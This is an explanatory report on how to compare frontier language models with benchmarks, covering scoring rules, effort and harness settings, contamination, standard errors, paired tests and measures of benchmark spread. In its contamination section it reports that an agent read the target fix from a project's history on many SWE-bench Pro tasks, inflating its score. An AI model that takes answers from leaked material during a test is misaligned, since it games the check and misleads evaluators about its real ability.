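# Choosing benchmarks that tell frontier language models apart, and using one as a reliability gate

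## What benchmark scores are and what choosing between top models requires

Evaluators compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. AI companies publish scores when they release a model, independent testers run many of the same tests, and buyers and policymakers often read the results as a ranking. Reading them this way is reasonable when one model is far stronger than another, but much harder to justify for frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, because their scores are often within a few points of each other.

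Suppose a company had to choose a model at the end of October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had just released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite index (one number computed from several benchmark scores). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed with 57. Opus cost $10.04 per index task and Astra $6.24. The gaps on some individual benchmarks were larger, and each model led on some of them. Opus led by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, and by 68% to 64% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions. Astra led by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. A one-point lead on the index is also unreliable, because a model's listed score can change by that much. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed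 Opus 5.5 at 59. By then, newer models from both companies held the first two places.

The same thing happens in a different index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A buyer who chose a coding model by its overall score would choose the wrong one. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two in Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

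### How a test run becomes a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. In the simplest case an attempt at an item earns 1 or 0, and the score is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. With 66 items and three runs of each, that means dividing by 198. The tests in the Intelligence Index show how much can vary behind a percentage, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out:

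| Benchmark | Task | Items | Runs per item | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Answer a reasoning or knowledge question | 1,000 | 1 | A second model judges the answer equal to the reference answer |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete a job in a computer terminal | 66 | 3 | The result passes a test suite |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of an open-source project | 132 | 3 | Tests and a model judge with a rubric; one failed blocking check gives zero |
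| GDP.pdf | Answer from a long document | 100 | 5 | A model judge finds every rubric criterion met |
| AA-Briefcase | Produce files for office work | 91 | 1 | Wins in paired comparisons, converted to a chess-style rating |

Grading is easiest when a program can compare the answer with a key, as it can for a number or a multiple-choice letter. Test suites can grade code automatically by running it and checking the results. Free text usually needs another language model as judge, whose mistakes then affect the score. Answer keys can also be wrong. In its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis corrected the keys for two questions in a 25-question test of long documents, updated the grading model, and warned that old and new raw scores were not directly comparable.

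The scoring rule matters at least as much as the grader. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on this benchmark. Even a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks if its misses were independent (0.92 to the 13th power is about 0.34). Real misses probably cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how strict the rule is.

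Evaluators also have to decide how to score repeated runs. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, each run three times. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved around three quarters of the questions at least once, but the firm counts only those solved in all three runs, which gave Kimi 45% and Astra 63%. Refusals require a scoring decision too. Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, the larger test from which HLE-Diamond derives. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked at or near the top where an older Claude model answered in its place, and dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures.

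Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe a benchmark score as an inference about ability, though most readers treat it as a direct measurement. They reworded benchmark questions without changing the meaning and found that estimated performance could shift by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The largest shifts came from small open models, so the figure should not be applied to frontier models, but the original wording is still only one of many the question writers could have used.

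### Why a score belongs to a configuration

A published score describes a model configuration, meaning a model run at a stated effort level with stated tools and surrounding software. The effort level controls how much computation the model spends on a task. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, and that maximum effort costs about ten times as much per task. A buyer who runs Opus at low effort to save money therefore doesn't get the performance that earned the 58. The 23-point difference is much larger than the one-point gap between Opus and Astra, and it puts Opus at low effort just below Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker Anthropic model that scores 36 at its own maximum effort.

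How much the effort setting changes a score depends on the model and the test. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis work in large organisations, Opus 5.5's score rises from 32.6 at low effort through 49.6 and 55.5 to 59.5 at extra-high. But *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean, found that reducing effort by one step lowered Claude Opus 5's score by only 2.1 points and did not lower Claude Fable 5's, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost much more. The paper also warns that effort labels are specific to each provider, so "high" at one company may not mean the same amount of computation as "high" at another. The difficulty of the test also matters. DeepSeek's paper on its own model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports that greater effort raised its score on a hard mathematics test from 25.3%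 to 65.6%, while its scores stayed stable on tests it had already nearly mastered.

Models can also solve fewer tasks at higher effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. They ran each task once per setting, so the difference may well be due to chance.

Tools change scores in much the same way. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and 57.9%, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). Claude leads in both conditions, but comparing GPT-5.5's score with tools to Claude's score without them would put GPT-5.5 ahead.

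For tasks with many steps, the software around the model may matter most. This software, called a harness or scaffold, feeds the task to the model, runs the tools the model requests, and decides when to stop or retry. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under that harness and 55.4% under a different one. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited the older SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that a single model's scores ranged by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, while the top thirty entries ranged by only 8.8. Different teams submitted the entries at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the entire 29.8-point range.

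How much this should worry a buyer depends on what the buyer will run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings would hold up if test conditions changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone, across scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. A company can therefore put some trust in the published order if it will use the tested product as it stands, but has much weaker evidence if it will plug the model into its own software.

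The company hosting the model and the version of the benchmark are also parts of a configuration, and they are easy to overlook. Several companies may host the same open model, and Artificial Analysis found that 24 of 103 such services scored below its own reference copy. One service capped the length of the model's output, which cut off about half of its answers on a science test and lowered its score to 22.3%, compared with 55.4% for the reference copy. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and 57 on version 5.

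### Spread, saturation and agreement

The spread of a benchmark is how far apart the top models' scores are. The best three scores on HLE-Diamond in October were 68%, 64% and 60%, a spread of eight points. Whether eight points is enough to rank the models depends on the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a measured score, which can be large when there are few items. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a rerun of an identical configuration on 15 customer-service tasks in which the score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. A benchmark has separation when its spread is large enough relative to this noise to support a ranking.

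Saturation occurs when top models' scores approach the highest score a benchmark can register and no longer separate the models well. Questions that every leading model solves add equally to each model's total, which narrows the percentage gaps between them. When Artificial Analysis adopted CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, it dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 72% to 61%. If both models had also answered the other 30 correctly, the lead on the full set would have been about six points.

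Rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models, from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. Terminal-Bench-Science ranks Astra first, Opus 5.5 second and GPT-6.1 Sol third. CritPt v2 also ranks Astra first but swaps the other two. With only three models, that one swap is enough to lower the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers scrape the web and collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that explain the solutions. Items also end up in the question-and-answer sets used for later training, and some developers include them on purpose to score higher.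 Filters that search for matching text miss paraphrases and translations.

Evidence is mixed on how much contamination distorts rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of the same items, since a model that has memorised an item should do better on the original. The inflation was largely uniform across models, so it raised scores but seldom changed the order. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models before their final rounds of training) could reproduce complete questions and reference answers absent from their input. Giving those items zero credit changed the ranking. Both results can hold, because contamination reorders models only where some have absorbed more than others. Even uniform inflation is a problem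 when a buyer sets a minimum score, because every model then reaches it more easily than it should.

Agents can also find answers during the test. In the original SWE-bench Pro, the project's history could contain the fix that the task asked for. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the history was removed and network access was restricted, its extra-high score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort probably came from better searching. Private test sets are the common defence, but outsiders cannot check the quality of private questions. Tests with private items or held-out answers now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index.

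### Three jobs for a benchmark

A buyer can use a benchmark for three purposes: to rank the leading models, to cover a subject that the other tests miss, or to exclude models that are too unreliable to use. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another. SWE-bench Verified separates strong coding systems from weak ones very well, so it could screen out a weak system, but it is a poor way to choose between two strong ones. Liu and colleagues measured its internal consistency, roughly how far its items agree about which systems are better, at 0.994 over all 134 entries but only 0.475 over the top ten.

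On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. But of the questions Astra did not get right, it answered 59% incorrectly instead of declining. A buyer who wants the most knowledge would keep Astra on the list, but one who can't tolerate invented facts might rule it out before looking at anything else.

A reliability gate is a minimum of that kind, a reliability result that a model must reach before its other scores count. The term isn't standard, but the idea has precedents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to score AI agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It leaves safety out of the overall average and treats it as a hard constraint, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and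 causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score.

Reliability in this sense is a property of the model. It means how dependably the model avoids false answers and repeats its successes. Psychologists who study tests use the same word for how steady a test's results are, which is safer to call "measurement precision". A model that solves each item on half its attempts is very unreliable, but a test with 3,000 items would still measure its average score with great precision. Precision can also improve without any change in the models. When Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 runs per question on its long-document test, the average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6.

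## Telling a real gap between two models from noise

HLE-Diamond has 1,000 items, and a different 1,000 of the same kind would have given every model a slightly different score. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, 68% to 64%, could therefore be partly or even wholly due to which questions the test happens to contain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied long-established statistical methods for estimating the size of this effect to language models, and much of current practice comes from that paper. It treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a very large pool of possible items. A buyer wants to know the score each model would get on the whole pool, and the published score is an estimate of that.

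### The error of a score and of a gap

If a model has probability p of answering a random item correctly, its result is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of such a result (the average squared distance from its mean) is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

standard error of a score = √(p(1 − p)/n)

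For Opus this is √(0.68 × 0.32/1,000), or about 1.5 points, and Astra's standard error is about the same. Both scores could be off, so the gap between them is less certain than either score alone. The variances of independent errors add, so if the two standard errors are a and b:

standard error of a gap = √(a² + b²)

This gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the gap between Opus and Astra. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so for a gap of four points it runs from just below 0 to about 8. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Because this interval includes 0, a tester with only the two totals can't rule out that the models are equally good.

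These two models were also four points apart on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra scored 63% and Opus 59%. But that benchmark has only 70 tasks, so the same formula gives a standard error of about 8 points and an interval from −12 to 20, which is compatible with a large lead for either model.

### Comparing the models item by item

The calculation so far treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. In fact both models answered the same ones, and some questions are hard for both. If the draw happened to include many hard questions, it lowered both scores and did little to the gap. A paired comparison takes this into account by working with the difference between the models on each item. When r is the correlation between their item results, the formula becomes:

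standard error of a paired gap = √(a² + b² − 2rab)

If r is 0.5, the standard error on HLE-Diamond falls from 2.1 points to 1.5, and the interval runs from about 1 to 7, which excludes 0.

At a correlation of 0.5, Opus and Astra would disagree on about 226 of the 1,000 items, with Opus alone correct on 133 and Astra alone correct on 93. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 450 items, split 245 to 205. Opus leads by 40 items in both cases, but that lead is much stronger evidence of a real gap when the models disagree on 226 items than when they disagree on 450.

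Assuming that r is 0.5 is consistent with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which measured the paired error for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. The standard error of a gap was usually about equal to the standard error of one model's score, which is what the formula gives when r is 0.5 and the two models score about the same. The correlation between Opus and Astra on HLE-Diamond could be different, but the interval excludes 0 whenever r is above about 0.07, so the gap would still be distinguishable from noise if r were well below 0.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, pairing with an r of 0.5 only reduces the standard error to 5.8 points, and the interval still runs from −7 to 15.

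A paired comparison requires both models' results on each item, but a buyer usually sees only total scores. Miller therefore asks developers who compare models to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. When they don't, a workable substitute is Wang's rule of thumb, which uses the standard error of one model's score as the standard error of the gap.

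### What repeated runs can reduce

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a score depends on luck in the answers as well as luck in the questions. If a tester runs each item K times and averages the results, the two parts combine like this:

variance of a score = (variance between items + variance between runs/K)/n

Repeated runs reduce only the second part, the variance between runs. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. Running every item twice lowers the total variance by a third, and running it four times lowers it by half, but even unlimited runs can't lower it by more than two thirds. Any further reduction has to come from adding items.

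Artificial Analysis runs each task in Terminal-Bench-Science three times, so the errors of 8 and 5.8 points, which assume a single run, are too large. Three runs would divide an error by √3 if none of it came from the choice of tasks, and by less otherwise. Even in the best case, the paired error would be 3.4 points and the interval would still include 0. Establishing a four-point lead would take nine runs per task under the same assumption.

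Pairing and repeated runs work well together because each removes noise that the other leaves. Wang's example is HumanEval, an older coding test of 164 problems, with models that solve about half of them. With one run and no pairing, two models must be 11 points apart before the difference is significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. In Wang's data, variation between runs is usually the larger part of the noise left after pairing. For two versions of one model in training, the standard error from this variation was about six times the standard error from the choice of questions. Frontier models from different companies probably differ more in which questions they tend to fail, so averaging should help less when comparing them.

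Testers sometimes lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to remove variation between runs. Miller advises against this. In the example above, if the questions are true-or-false with a one-word answer, a temperature of zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each item. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same and the tester can no longer reduce the error with more runs. Wang found a similar result on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where the total noise was similar at low and high temperature and only the split between run and item variance changed.

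Sometimes only the variation between runs matters. A company checking whether a hosting service serves the same model as the reference copy can compare their results on one fixed set of questions, and doesn't need to generalise to other questions. Most buyers do need to generalise, because their own tasks aren't in the benchmark. Wang therefore criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

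### How many items a small gap takes

The same formulas can show in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. A tester chooses a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, and a power, the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, usually 80%. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. For two models near the same accuracy p, with one run per item and no pairing, the number of items needed is:

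n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/gap²

For a gap of two points near 65%, this is about 8,900 items. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 halves the number.

| True gap, near 65% | Items needed, unpaired | Items needed, paired at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35,700 | 17,900 |
| 2 points | 8,900 | 4,500 |
| 4 points | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| 8 points | 560 | 280 |

The largest test in the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis, far fewer than 8,900. With one run per item, HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions can dependably detect gaps as small as about 6 points in an unpaired comparison and 4 in a paired one. For the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, those figures are about 23 and 16. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items, so adding a few dozen tasks to a small benchmark does little to shrink the gap it can detect.

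Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a three-point gap. The example assumes no variation between runs, and it contains an error. Its stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference between the models, but the paper uses 1/9. Correcting this lowers the answer to about 730 questions. But when each model answers each question once, is marked right or wrong, and scores near 65%, detecting a three-point gap takes about 2,000 questions even with pairing, so 1,000 can be too few.

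### Items that come in groups

All of this assumes that items are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or take many tasks from one software project, and a model that struggles with the passage will probably miss several of its questions. 1,000 such items carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. Clustered standard errors correct for this by including the covariance between results in the same group.

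The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, which made the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

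*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows with a small mathematics model that the number of groups can matter more than the number of items. Qiu drew 100 school problems from a collection that contains many variants of each problem template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates it contained the true score only about half the time. Tasks from one software repository are much less alike than variants of one template. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories in SWE-bench Verified, instead of 40 at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

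In a comparison between two models, grouping matters mainly if one model's advantage changes from group to group. Pairing removes much of the problem when both models do badly on the same passages. But if one is better at physics tasks and the other at biology tasks, the gap will depend on the mix of subjects.

Clustered errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, takes all its tasks from four scenarios, which give very little evidence about how a model would do on a fifth. Qiu addresses this by estimating the variation between groups from earlier results on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, ten past submissions were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

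### Resampling, small tests and many pairs

A tester who has the item results can skip most of the algebra by using the bootstrap. A program draws a sample of 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the benchmark, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' results on every item it draws, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of samples in which the order reverses measures how fragile the ranking is. With an item correlation of 0.5, Astra would overtake Opus on HLE-Diamond in about 0.4% of samples. On Terminal-Bench-Science with single runs, the order would reverse in about a quarter of them.

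Resampling should draw the same items for both models. Wang shows why with two training runs that started from the same model, one of which stayed ahead on SWE-bench Verified throughout. Resampling each run's results separately often reversed their order. Paired resampling put the lead at 1.7 standard errors, and also averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Small tests need a further correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* bases its intervals on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many items follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked these intervals on simulated tests where the true accuracy was known. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The central limit theorem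 method fails completely at scores of 0% or 100%. A model that solves 20 of 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%.

Two easy replacements do much better, according to Bowyer and colleagues. The Wilson interval is a formula for proportions that pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. For 20 successes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely, then updates on the results. It also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is probably what a buyer most wants to know. The choice of method matters less for scores in the middle of the range. Astra's 63% on 70 tasks gets an interval of 52% to 74% from the ordinary formula and 51% to 73% from Wilson's, so the main problem with Terminal-Bench-Science is that it has too few tasks.

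The more pairs of models a tester compares, the more likely it is that at least one gap will look real by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still pass a 5% test. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, the gap must then exceed 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Opus's paired lead on HLE-Diamond is about 2.7 standard errors, which is enough when comparing only the top three models (three pairs, threshold 2.4) but not when comparing ten. A buyer who decides beforehand which two models to compare needs no correction.

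Splitting a benchmark into parts also multiplies the comparisons. Artificial Analysis reports that Opus and Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, while Opus led by 58% to 50% on the knowledge half. The knowledge gap is about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing, and it would remain significant after correcting for two comparisons. It is therefore better supported than the overall lead, which is little evidence of a difference in reasoning. By contrast, the company's list of leaders on nine benchmarks includes Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67% on 66 tasks. With so few tasks and many strong models, first place depends partly on luck.

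### How people read error bars

Readers often misunderstand the error bars that developers publish. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that most AI company charts with error bars show one standard error on each side of the score. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does, and conclude that two models differ whenever their bars don't overlap. A 95% interval is about twice as wide.

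Error bars on the same HLE-Diamond scores can mislead in both directions. With bars of one standard error, Opus covers 66.5% to 69.5% and Astra 62.5% to 65.5%. These bars don't overlap, although an unpaired comparison doesn't quite rule out a tie. With 95% intervals, Opus covers 65% to 71% and Astra 61% to 67%. These bars overlap, although a paired comparison would probably find a real difference. Overlap is a poor test because it ignores pairing and because two scores are rarely both far off in opposite directions. Arawjo notes that when two 95% intervals just touch, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time, far below the usual 5% threshold. Charting the gap itself, with its own interval, avoids the problem.

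Error bars are often unlabelled as well. Arawjo found that Scale AI published a plus-or-minus figure without explaining what it represented, and that Anthropic described some error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without giving a confidence level. Resampling within problems would normally capture variation between runs but not between problems, so those bars may be too short for a buyer's purposes. The only organization Arawjo found using labelled 95% intervals was METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete.

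Academic papers have done little better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly all of these papers predate Miller's, so practice may have improved since. The review also didn't cover benchmarks that companies released on their own. It recommends reporting the number of items, justifying that it is large enough, and giving an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

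### Whether sampling error is the main problem

Prompts, software and graders also change scores, sometimes by much more than a standard error, so the formulas above may miss the main source of error. The new harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by several times the 2.1-point error on HLE-Diamond. In their rewording experiments, Jo and Wilson found a systematic difference between the original wording and the reworded versions in 38 of 56 combinations of model and task. A larger test written in the same style would have the same bias.

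Such an effect matters less for a comparison if it is the same size for both models. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests and adopted a new version of one benchmark. Claude Opus 5 then scored 63 on the Intelligence Index. The Decoder had earlier reported its score as 61, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5. The two-point rise was twice the size of that lead, but scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed largely the same.

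Rewording is more troublesome because it doesn't affect all models the same way. Jo and Wilson found no pattern in the direction of the bias, and on one rhyming task the original wording put one model at a disadvantage and favoured two others. They found some bias in GPT-4.1 too. A paired comparison on a single set of wordings can't detect this bias, however many items it has.

The sceptic is therefore right that a standard error understates the uncertainty, but this means that a lead too small by that measure would also be too small if the full uncertainty were counted. The four-point gap on Terminal-Bench-Science fails this test, so testers can set it aside without checking whether the prompts, harness and grader are fair. Opus's lead on HLE-Diamond probably passes, so it is worth checking whether it would hold with a different wording or grader. Jo and Wilson suggest accounting for wording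 by writing several versions of each question, treating them as a group, and resampling whole groups. Testers could do the same with harnesses, though they would have to pay for another full run of the benchmark for each additional harness.

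## Measuring how far a benchmark spreads the top models

A standard error shows whether two particular models differ. To choose between benchmarks, a buyer also needs a measure of how well each one separates the leading models as a group. Researchers have proposed several, and the same benchmark can look excellent by one and useless by another.

### Range and standard deviation

The simplest measure is the range, the best score minus the k-th best for a chosen k. The top three scores on HLE-Diamond are 68%, 64% and 60%, so their range is 8 points. The range never shrinks as k increases. On the Intelligence Index, the top three models span 3 points, from 58 to 55, but the top six span 8, because Artificial Analysis puts the sixth, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 50. A fair comparison of two benchmarks' ranges therefore requires the same number of models on each, and preferably the same models.

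A buyer should also count only the best configuration of each model, because listing one model several times fills the top places with similar scores and shrinks the range. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the three highest entries on the original Humanity's Last Exam are 61.4%, 59.1% and 58.7%, but the second and third are both Claude Fable 5.1 at different effort levels.

The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, uses every score, but it can be higher on a test that leaves models tied than on one that ranks them all. Suppose five models score 70, 68, 66, 64 and 62 on one test, which ranks all five if the noise is small. The standard deviation is 2.8 points. On a second test they score 70, 70, 62, 62 and 62, which leaves two groups of tied models, and the standard deviation rises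 to 3.9. The range is 8 points on both tests.

Neither measure accounts for noise. On CritPt v2, the 40-question physics test, the top three models score between 61% and 72%, a wider range than on HLE-Diamond. But with one run per question, the standard error of the gap between first and third place is about 10 points, compared with about 2 on HLE-Diamond. A buyer who looked only at the range would choose CritPt v2, even though it gives weaker evidence about which model is better.

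### Dividing by the average score

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, propose a discriminability score, which compares the standard deviation with the average score:

discriminability score = (standard deviation/mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

They ran 11 open models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The models came from four families and had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). As a rule of thumb, they consider a score above 0.4 good and one below 0.2 minimal. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, scored 0.74, while MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored 0.16.

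Most of this difference comes from the mean. The models averaged 19% on AIME, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and 71% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 12 points. AIME spread them only about a quarter more widely, but dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes it look nearly five times as discriminating. This measure favors hard tests because their means are low.

Counting wrong answers instead of right ones shows how arbitrary this is. The standard deviations stay the same, but the means become 81% for AIME and 29% for MATH-500. The discriminability score is then 0.18 for AIME and 0.39 for MATH-500, so the order reverses even though the models' answers are the same.

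AIME's small size also makes its spread look larger. It has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and two models that differ by one problem count as more than 2 points apart. Having so few problems also gives each score a sampling error of about 7 points, which widens the observed spread. Removing that error leaves nearly equal standard deviations of about 13 points for AIME and 12 for MATH-500.

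When Qian and colleagues resampled their data, the 95% interval for the discriminability score was 0.54 to 1.19 for AIME and 0.09 to 0.52 for MATH-500. The intervals come close but don't overlap, so AIME's higher score is probably not due to sampling chance. But resampling can't correct for the effect of dividing by the mean, because every resampled score includes that division.

The rule of thumb doesn't transfer to frontier models either. The top three on HLE-Diamond have a mean score of 64 and a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and all three pairs are more than 2 points apart, so the discriminability score is 0.05. This is far below the 0.2 limit, mainly because three frontier models are much more alike than a group ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

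### Signal and noise

Developers have a related problem. They often train small models on several candidate datasets and use the best dataset for a large model, hoping that the order will hold. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a property of benchmarks that predicts when it does. They measure two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score of the models

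noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last training checkpoints/mean of those scores

Scores on some benchmarks vary widely between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, even when the model is barely changing. A small lead on such a benchmark means little. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread between models' scores by this variation between checkpoints. Both quantities contain a mean, and the means roughly cancel, so the ratio doesn't favour hard tests as the discriminability score does.

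They tested it with models trained on 25 different datasets, measuring how often small models of up to 750 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise predicted this well alone, but their ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks. They also tried about 20 other measures of spread in place of the signal. The range and the standard deviation, each divided by the mean, both accounted for 57%. The plain range accounted for 46%, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for only 9%. A developer can therefore use either the range or the standard deviation relative to the mean, as long as it is then divided by the noise.

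A buyer can't calculate this ratio for frontier models because it requires checkpoints that companies don't release. The standard error of the gap between the first and last model is the natural substitute for the noise, and calculating it requires only the scores and the number of questions.

### Whether spread among small models carries over

Much of the research on benchmark quality uses small open models, since they are cheap to run and their developers publish the details. The results may not apply to frontier models, as MATH-500 shows. The 11 models in *Benchmark²* scored from 49% to 87% on this test, a spread of 38 points. The five best scores collected in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) were only one point apart, from 98.2% to 99.2%, and came from models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

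Heineman and colleagues calculated the signal-to-noise ratio for models at four sizes, which shows how a benchmark's usefulness changes along the way:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 28.2 | 47.0 | 60.4 | 27.2 |
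| Minerva MATH 500 (mathematics problems) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

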